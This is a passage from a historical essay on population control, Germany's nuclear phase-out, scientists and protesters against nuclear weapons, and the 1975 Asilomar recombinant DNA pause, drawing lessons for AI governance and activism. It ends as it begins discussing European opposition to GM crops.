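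The equations resembled those for steering a missile, where an engineer picks a target and calculates how to reach it, but people, unlike missiles, can object. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data and that Song's approach ignored what the policy would do to people. Liang Zhongtang, a critic who took part in key meetings, argued that rural families would find having only one child unthinkable. They relied on sons to work the land and to support them in old age. Leaders who had just turned back to science after the Cultural Revolution found Song's precise numbers more persuasive.

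In 1983 alone, doctors in China sterilised more than 20 million people, many under heavy pressure. Some couples abandoned baby girls or aborted female fetuses, and by the early 2000s about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. Liang got permission in 1985 to let farmers in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Yicheng's population then grew more slowly than the country's. One county isn't conclusive evidence, but the result suggests that much of the coercion was unnecessary even for the government's goal of slowing population growth.

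### What governments wanted anyway

Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the best-known history of the movement, follows the experts, foundations and UN agencies that spread population control from country to country. According to First Things' *The Population Bomb*, Connelly dismisses as simplistic the story that the West forced it on the poor. Many Indian and Chinese officials wanted smaller populations to make their countries richer and stronger. Times Higher Education's review, also titled *Fatal Misconception*, adds that at least as many population controllers seem to have been fervent nationalists as internationalists.

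The foreign movement therefore made more difference at some steps than at others. It trained officials, paid for clinics, and made targets and incentive payments look like normal public health. Without it, India's programme would probably have been smaller. But no foreign funder told Gandhi to suspend civil liberties, which the quotas depended on. In China, Vice-Premier Chen Muhua and several provinces were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before Song's projections reached most of the top leaders. His model probably helped turn a strong preference into a nearly universal rule. Ehrlich's part was smaller than his admirers or critics tend to suggest, though Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, thinks his emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies.

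It's also unclear how much population control accomplished. In China, fertility fell from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three during the 1970s, before the one-child policy. In Brazil, it fell from about six in 1960 to below 2.5 by 2000, although the government never ran a population control programme. Voluntary services can speed up such a decline. In the Matlab district of Bangladesh, women in villages that family-planning workers visited regularly had fewer children than women in similar villages nearby. The coercion is much harder to defend when services that people wanted could produce part of the decline.

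### The bet and the slow correction

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. He thought that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich's group would. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

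The bet was a fair test of Ehrlich's confidence, since he chose the metals himself, but it does not prove that worries about limits are foolish, as people often claim. Metal prices swing with recessions and wars, and 1980 came near the end of a boom. Economists who later replayed the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices also do not measure hunger, extinct species or carbon dioxide, which people can emit for free in most places. A win for Ehrlich would not have shown that famine was coming or that governments should sterilise people.

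Losing the bet did not change Paul Ehrlich's mind much. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, he accepted that the new crops had done better than he expected. The Stanford Woods Institute reported that late in life he said he would change the emphasis of parts of The Population Bomb. But in 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had helped write it, called the book too optimistic about the future. Institutions were also slow to change their views. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population awards to Indira Gandhi and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme. China kept a one-child limit for many couples until the end of 2015, when its fertility had been below replacement for more than twenty years. India's sterilisation drive had ended within two years because the people it hurt could vote.

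### From Wyhl to Fukushima

Opposition to nuclear power grew in the 1970s, when governments were planning reactors near homes and farms. In February 1975 winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, and the state never built it. Two years later police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Some activists had come from the campaign against nuclear weapons, while others worried about accidents, waste or the power of large utilities. The movement gained many more supporters after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979.

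The German movement lasted longer because it gained a political party. The Greens formed in 1980, with opposition to nuclear power as a founding cause, and entered the national government in 1998. That government agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but on 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks. Merkel shut eight of the country's 17 reactors almost at once and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Fukushima was a trigger event for a movement that had been preparing for more than thirty years, and such preparation helps a movement whether or not its demand is wise.

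### Counting the cost of closing reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants, along with demand, weather and fuel prices. They used it to predict each plant's hourly output from 2010 to 2017, with and without the closures.

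The closures cut nuclear generation by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and the rest came from imports, gas and lignite, a dirty brown coal. Carbon dioxide emissions from electricity generation rose by 13%. The extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, broken down as follows.

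| Annual effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of running plants and importing power | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste (a benefit) | −0.2 |

The largest number is also the least certain. It is based on a value of $7.9 million per life, and a value of $3 million would reduce the total to $6.4 billion. When the researchers estimated deaths using readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of those deaths fell by about half, to $4.3 billion. The closures may also have encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power, and accounting for that reduces the total to $10.4 billion. In the version they published two years later, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

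Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths to the whole policy, fewer than 500 a year. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts the number above 20,000 in *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*. The gap comes partly from different assumptions about which coal plants would have closed if the reactors had stayed open.

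A large enough risk of an accident could still justify the closures. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the chance of a Fukushima-sized disaster in Germany over 21 years would have to be about one in three. Repeating the calculation with the lowest figure in their later range gives about one in eleven. They cite an estimate that such a disaster has a 50% chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk was about 1% or less over those 21 years. The closures look like a mistake even on assumptions that favour them, though someone who cares much more about one huge disaster than about many scattered deaths could disagree.

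In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out. A wrecked reactor is visible and its owner is known, but doctors cannot tell which patients died because of a particular coal plant. The people harmed by the reactor closures therefore never formed a group that could object. Some companies also gained, since operating profits at hard coal plants rose by 64%. Much of the harm came from closing the reactors first and giving coal plants until 2038. A movement that had asked Germany to close its coal plants first could still have ended up with both closed.

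### Would costs have stopped nuclear power anyway?

Campaigners probably deserve less blame, or credit, for the decline of nuclear power in the United States than people usually give them. By September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly after the oil crisis, and reactors were expensive to finance. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, then ordered no more for about thirty years. The decline had begun years before the Three Mile Island accident, and Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, disputes that the accident and the protesters were its main causes.

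But construction costs depended partly on the opposition. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a finding that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished later had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants, before interest. Regulators changed the safety rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Campaigners pressed for stricter rules, including in court, though the accident would have brought new rules anyway. Other countries controlled costs better, so the rise was not inevitable.

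High construction costs can reduce campaigners' share of the blame for reactors that were never built, but not for the German closures, because the owners had already paid for those reactors and could run them cheaply.

### When a warning prevents the harm

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who predicted it often say that their warning prevented it. This can be true, as it was for the ozone layer. Governments acted on a forecast, and scientists can show that this saved the ozone layer because they understand the chemistry and have measured the fall in CFCs. Without that kind of evidence, we can't tell whether a warning prevented a disaster or the disaster was never coming.

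Ehrlich's forecast does badly on this test. He wrote in 1968 that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", so he can't claim that his warning prevented it. His book also came too late. Norman Borlaug began breeding the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s with Rockefeller money, and India had a record harvest the year the book appeared. Earlier and more moderate warnings have a better claim to credit, because fear of hunger was one reason the Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for crop research. Those warnings led people to grow more food, which would have been worth doing even if the fear had been exaggerated.

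Critics of nuclear power have a stronger case on safety than on closures. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work if a reactor lost its water. Public hearings revealed that some of the government's engineers had similar doubts, and regulators tightened the rules at the end of 1973. There is a record of who raised the problem, what changed and why. It doesn't show how many accidents the new rules prevented, but engineers can at least test a cooling system. The reactors also went on producing electricity without burning coal.

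## Scientists and protesters against nuclear weapons

In June 1945, two months before the United States bombed Hiroshima, seven scientists at the University of Chicago warned their government about the atomic bomb they had helped to build. They set an example for the engineers who questioned reactor cooling systems in 1971, and they are the closest precedent for AI researchers who warn about their own field. Over the next forty-five years, scientists advised officials, lobbied Congress and held private talks with Soviet colleagues, while mass movements protested against bomb tests and new missiles. No nuclear war has followed, but deterrence and luck could also explain that, so it is more useful to ask how far the scientists and protesters influenced particular decisions.

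### Warnings from inside the bomb project

The physicist James Franck, a refugee from Nazi Germany, chaired the Chicago committee. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. The committee's Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science and other countries could catch up within a few years. The committee believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

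Franck took the report to Washington, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson probably never read it. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Franck's committee was right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But it had no access to the few people making the decision, and it wrote the report when the bomb was nearly ready.

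Szilard had already asked other physicists in 1939 to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that they had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that this meant the Americans were working on a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

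### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

The scientists had more success after the war, when they campaigned in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving military officers run atomic energy and set harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to oppose it, joined them into a national federation, and sent young physicists to lobby in Washington, where politicians were eager to meet people who had built the bomb. In August 1946 President Truman signed a different act, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, that put five civilians in charge.

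The scientists had help from officials in Truman's budget office, who also disliked the first bill. But the scientists got less than they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress added strict secrecy rules and a military committee to advise the civilians. The scientists had changed who controlled the weapons, but the new Atomic Energy Commission also wanted more of them and built them very quickly. By 1960 the United States had more than 18,000.

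International control failed altogether. In March 1946 a government advisory group whose leading scientist was Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The group thought inspection alone would not work, because a country could secretly divert material from a plant it was allowed to run. If no country could legally run such a plant, inspectors who found a country running one would know at once that it was cheating.

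Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators must always be punished and that no country could veto its own punishment. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy its bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

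Hatz reports two explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Baruch's terms made the plan easier to refuse, but in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so milder terms would probably have failed too. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb.

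### Pugwash

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the American bomb project in 1944 when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes him as the only scientist to quit for moral reasons. In 1955 he helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell launch a manifesto against nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. In Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat credits Russell with starting the conferences that followed. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first, in July 1957, on condition that it be held in Pugwash, a Nova Scotia village where he had a lodge. Twenty-two scientists came, three of them from the Soviet Union.

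The scientists attended as individuals and met in private, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments. Afterwards they told officials at home what they had heard. Soviet scientists needed permission to travel and had to defend official policy. But their closeness to the state also let them take arguments to people in power whom no American campaigner could reach.

The private channel depended on Pugwash's respectable reputation, which was hard to keep. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd portrayed the American participants as dupes of Soviet propaganda. Eaton had accepted the Lenin Peace Prize the year before, and Pugwash's leaders tried to keep him at a distance. But they were short of money, and in 1967 they asked him for another $10,000.

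The historian Paul Rubinson wrote Open Philanthropy's studies of Pugwash and nuclear nonproliferation. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises the Pugwash study. Rubinson's case for Pugwash's influence rests mainly on two treaties, the test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The American Pugwash group thought it needed $50,000 in 1963, about $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it ran on roughly half that. Karnofsky found Rubinson's case fairly strong, which would make Pugwash remarkably cheap for what it did. He doubted that funders would find many similar bargains today, because a series of conferences between top scientists would easily raise that much.

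### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. The accident triggered a campaign in Japan that collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons within two years. Americans worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. It fell on grass and passed into cows' milk, and the body stores it in bones and teeth as it does calcium.

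In December 1958, scientists and other residents of St Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. They eventually collected about 300,000. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. The survey measured exposure rather than illness, so it could not show how many children fallout would harm. But it helped parents understand and take part in what had been a dispute between experts.

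That same month, women across the United States left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against testing. Dagmar Wilson, an illustrator of children's books, started the protest with a few friends, and it grew into Women Strike for Peace. The organisers claimed 50,000 strikers, though the historian Amy Swerdlow, herself a member, could account for only about 12,000. When a congressional committee investigated the group for communist links in December 1962, the women brought babies to the hearing and applauded each other's testimony, and newspapers mocked the committee. The women presented themselves as worried mothers, which protected them from the kind of attack that had hurt Pugwash.

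In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, credited both Pugwash and the protesters. After a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban, and in 1987 he wrote that such contacts had been very important to him. But he gave Women Strike for Peace, the campaign group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Both accounts could be true, since private contacts could show what the Soviets might accept, while the protests gave Kennedy a political reason to seek a deal. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments.

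Rubinson's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) is more cautious about the years before Kennedy, concluding that Pugwash scientists influenced American policy only occasionally in the late 1950s. In 1960, President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told a Pugwash leader, "I am not at all sure about the value of these conferences."

The most specific idea from Pugwash was meant for a stricter treaty that never came about. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic instruments, or "black boxes", that would detect underground tests and reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev soon offered to accept three on Soviet soil. The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the treaty they signed and no longer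 needed the boxes.

The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Fallout dropped sharply, which protected children as the campaigners had wanted but also removed their most persuasive argument against the bomb. Many supporters left the movement while both sides kept building weapons.

### The ABM Treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles that could shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists thought these defences would make war more likely. If one side could stop some missiles, the other would build more to get through. In a crisis, each side might also be tempted to attack first, because its defences would then face only the weapons that had survived. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two small defensive sites, and they cut this to one in 1974.

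The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists learned the case against missile defence from Americans at Pugwash and related meetings, then passed it on to their leaders. The evidence that they learned it from Americans is good. The head of the Soviet Pugwash group was sceptical of the case in January 1964, but two Americans who knew him said he had become more sympathetic by the end of the year.

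There is much less evidence for the second step. In June 1967 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin was still telling President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. Soviet leaders later accepted limits, but they also heard the American argument from American officials, wanted better relations, and may have decided that the defences would not work. The scientists' argument could have been decisive if Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology, but if they had already given up on it, they sacrificed little by signing the treaty and did not need scientists to persuade them. The available Soviet records don't settle which was true.

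Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that private diplomacy is hard to assess and that many records are still secret. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call Pugwash's impact on world politics "modest". Pugwash probably helped with both treaties, but the evidence doesn't show that either depended on it.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. Pugwash (2002) attributes the American withdrawal partly to a small, well-placed group in Congress that had championed missile defence through the 1990s. That group also worked from inside government, and the scientists had no comparable group of senators to defend the treaty.

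### The Nuclear Freeze

By 1980 the superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons. That year Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a short proposal for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Few voters could follow the numerical limits in earlier treaties, but a freeze was easy to understand, which is probably why AI campaigners borrowed the word in 2026 for their "Freeze AI" demand. Forsberg also thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one. Because the freeze applied to both sides, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone.

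The campaign began locally. In November 1980 voters in western Massachusetts backed a freeze in 59 of 62 towns, including many that also voted for Ronald Reagan. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant* emphasises a handful of large donors, and reports that three foundations spent about $7 million on anti-nuclear groups from 1974 to 1982. But that money alone can't explain the size of the movement. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York during a UN session on disarmament, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That autumn the freeze won referendums in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

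The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Amendments had weakened the second resolution, which was not binding. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate set the freeze aside in October. The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election to Reagan, who won 49 states.

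Neither country froze its weapons. As with the Equal Rights Amendment, most people liked the principle, but it rarely decided their vote. The simple demand also made it easy for members of Congress to vote for a symbolic resolution and a new missile in the same month.

### Greenham Common

In Europe the protests were about particular missiles, the new American ones that NATO had decided in 1979 to station there in response to Soviet SS-20s. In September 1981 a small group of women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in Berkshire that was due to receive 96 cruise missiles, and set up camp outside. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the fence. The missiles began to arrive in November 1983, after Margaret Thatcher's government had easily won re-election.

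The European protests may have had more effect on American proposals. In November 1981, after huge marches in several capitals, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Europeans to welcome it and Moscow to refuse it. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to much the same terms in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The last cruise missiles left Greenham in 1991, though some campaigners stayed until 2000.

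### Did protest change Reagan's policy?

Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of the disarmament movement, thinks popular pressure pushed Reagan towards arms control and influenced Gorbachev too. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that the Freeze led the administration to negotiate sooner. The timing fits Knopf's claim, since Reagan had delayed talks on long-range weapons, then proposed them in May 1982 as the movement was growing fast.

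Reagan told protesters against nuclear weapons "I'm with you" in April 1982, then complained that October that the Soviets were manipulating them. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, reverses the order and cites the remarks as a dramatic change in what Reagan said. Reagan seems to have been competing with the movement for public support, not gradually adopting its view. Better evidence is his 1983 remark to his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons.

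Other historians give more credit to Gorbachev. The Soviets walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, and no major agreement followed until after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the Freeze movement was already shrinking. Reagan's admirers argue that his military build-up forced the Soviets to bargain. Reagan had also hated nuclear weapons for years, so he may have wanted to abolish them even without the protests.

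Gorbachev's role does not rule out help from activists and scientists. He told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views, according to Rubinson, whom Karnofsky cites. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a Pugwash participant who advised Gorbachev, let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. This showed that the Soviets would accept monitoring they had long resisted. It is stronger evidence of the scientists' influence than Gorbachev's remark to Rotblat, which may have been flattery.

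Harrison guesses that protest made Reagan's shift 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the later treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. Harrison had taken part in AI protests and based these numbers on a few hours' research on each case. Still, a larger effect on Reagan's shift is plausible, because protest probably made him more willing to talk, while the terms of the INF Treaty depended much more on who was in power in Moscow.

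The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Pugwash (2026) warned that the norms behind nuclear restraint were eroding and that countries might resume nuclear testing.

### What nuclear history can teach people about AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. They cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many critics reject the comparison because AI is mostly software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on its dangers the way they agreed on the bomb's after Hiroshima.

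Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction to a world where rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects. It can also warn people what not to do, and differences between the two cases can help with this. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects physical material, so its methods would not transfer easily to software that people can copy. An analogy can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Governments seriously debated international ownership of uranium in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI chips has a precedent.

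The review's conclusion is favourable partly because of how Hatz chose the works. Hatz included only those that used nuclear history to offer insights about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. That is sensible for a survey of lessons, but it favours writers who found the comparison worthwhile. The analogy can also make bad ideas respectable, as well as bold ones.

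The warnings are more useful because people can check them against the details. Toby Ord, for example, notes that Soviet spies got into the bomb project despite its heavy security. He concludes that an AI developer should not leave safety research until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and there would be little time for the research. Sastry and colleagues think governments could control advanced chips somewhat as they control uranium, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once someone releases a trained model, other people can copy it without rebuilding the facilities that produced it.

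## Genetic engineering: restraint by scientists and by public protest

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technology called recombinant DNA. People have since tried to restrain it in two very different ways. In 1974 the researchers themselves agreed to stop some experiments, then resumed them the next year under strict rules. In the late 1990s European protesters and their political allies stopped most genetically modified (GM) crops from being grown, against the advice of many scientists, and Europe still grows hardly any.

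### A letter and a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Two years later, scientists at a conference heard that a new method could join almost any two pieces of DNA. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy asked Berg to help.

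In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One might have spread antibiotic resistance or toxins among bacteria, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

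The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people came, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and Berg had the final say on whom to invite. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how it nearly ended without agreement. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions being proposed. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could face lawsuits and government regulation. This warning made them more determined to settle the matter themselves, and the organisers wrote a statement overnight. Only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

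The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. In 1976 the NIH turned this principle into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few kinds of experiment remained prohibited.

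Graded rules were easy to loosen as scientists learned more. The NIH made its first substantial changes at the end of 1978, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later ones. In January 1980 the NIH reduced the precautions for a weakened laboratory strain used in about 80% of the work, and in July 1981 it exempted experiments with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped run the Asilomar meeting, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

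No recombinant organism caused an epidemic. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, consider the early fears greatly overstated but still call Asilomar a remarkable success. The pause delayed research by about seven months, and American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, so it did not hold up the industry for long. The strict rules that followed probably delayed research more, because many experiments needed scarce special laboratories. Still, nobody could have known in 1974 that the risk was small, and most of the evidence that it was came from experiments that scientists did under the rules.

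### Why scientists complied

Berg had several advantages that Leo Szilard lacked when he tried to stop physicists publishing on fission. Very few people could do recombinant DNA experiments, as the microbiologist Michael Imperiale points out in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). These scientists knew each other, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to hide the work or publish it and face their colleagues. They were also used to following NIH committees, and the NIH could cut off their funding.

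Berg's committee also asked only for a short pause on some experiments, and a meeting was already planned to discuss how to resume them. Scientists had reason to fear harsher restrictions, since members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to regulate the research. None became law, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions in Congress.

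Companies did not depend on NIH grants, and sources disagree about why they followed the guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall say the companies complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies used their powers to make them comply. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, found that firms and their investors welcomed local regulation because it was predictable. Towns therefore passed more such laws even as people became less afraid of the research.

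Imperiale doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could work today, because the tools have become cheap and many more people have them. Financial interests would be another obstacle. A few weeks before the 1975 meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) thinks that if this had become public, people would have dismissed the scientists' self-regulation as a way to get rich.

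### Weapons, ethics and the public

The Asilomar organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety. Baltimore told the participants that recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology available for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses. Cobb (2025) reports in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the organisers deliberately left this out because opinion was split, with some participants defending a right to free inquiry. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later and covered such weapons anyway. But the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make them with recombinant DNA, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. The scientists' agreement had no effect on that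 programme, which was probably more dangerous than anything in a university laboratory.

The Asilomar meeting also gave little attention to ethics. When Berg described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing over whether anyone should engineer life at all. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how widely the press was already discussing "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s, so Asilomar's organisers were setting aside questions that many people had asked. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, thinks they had to, because the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision to let the NIH run voluntary controls.

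Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. The participants did not formally discuss it. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel of residents to study it. The panel had no experts in the field, yet after months of hearings it recommended letting the research go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards than the NIH required. This is some evidence that people outside the field could reach a sensible decision.

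In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the meeting's model of scientists governing themselves as its real legacy. Self-governance can win public acceptance for a while, but *Taking responsibility* concludes that it has eventually made people distrust scientists. This conclusion is hard to test, since people have distrusted scientists for many other reasons since 1975.

The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar tried to correct the omissions of the 1975 meeting. They invited about 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists, social scientists and many young researchers, and put biological weapons on the programme. But participants wanted to discuss too many things to agree on one statement. Instead they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of the participants. Berg's narrow guest list in 1975 was unfair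 to people with a stake in the outcome, but it probably helped that meeting reach a decision in four days.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

European activists began criticising genetic engineering in the 1980s, when few people had heard of it. They held international conferences, shared research and developed arguments about corporate power and the environment as well as safety. A 1990 EU law helped them by regulating crops by how they were made, so a slow-ripening tomato and a pest-resistant maize faced the same extra scrutiny if both were genetically engineered. American regulators mostly looked at the finished product.

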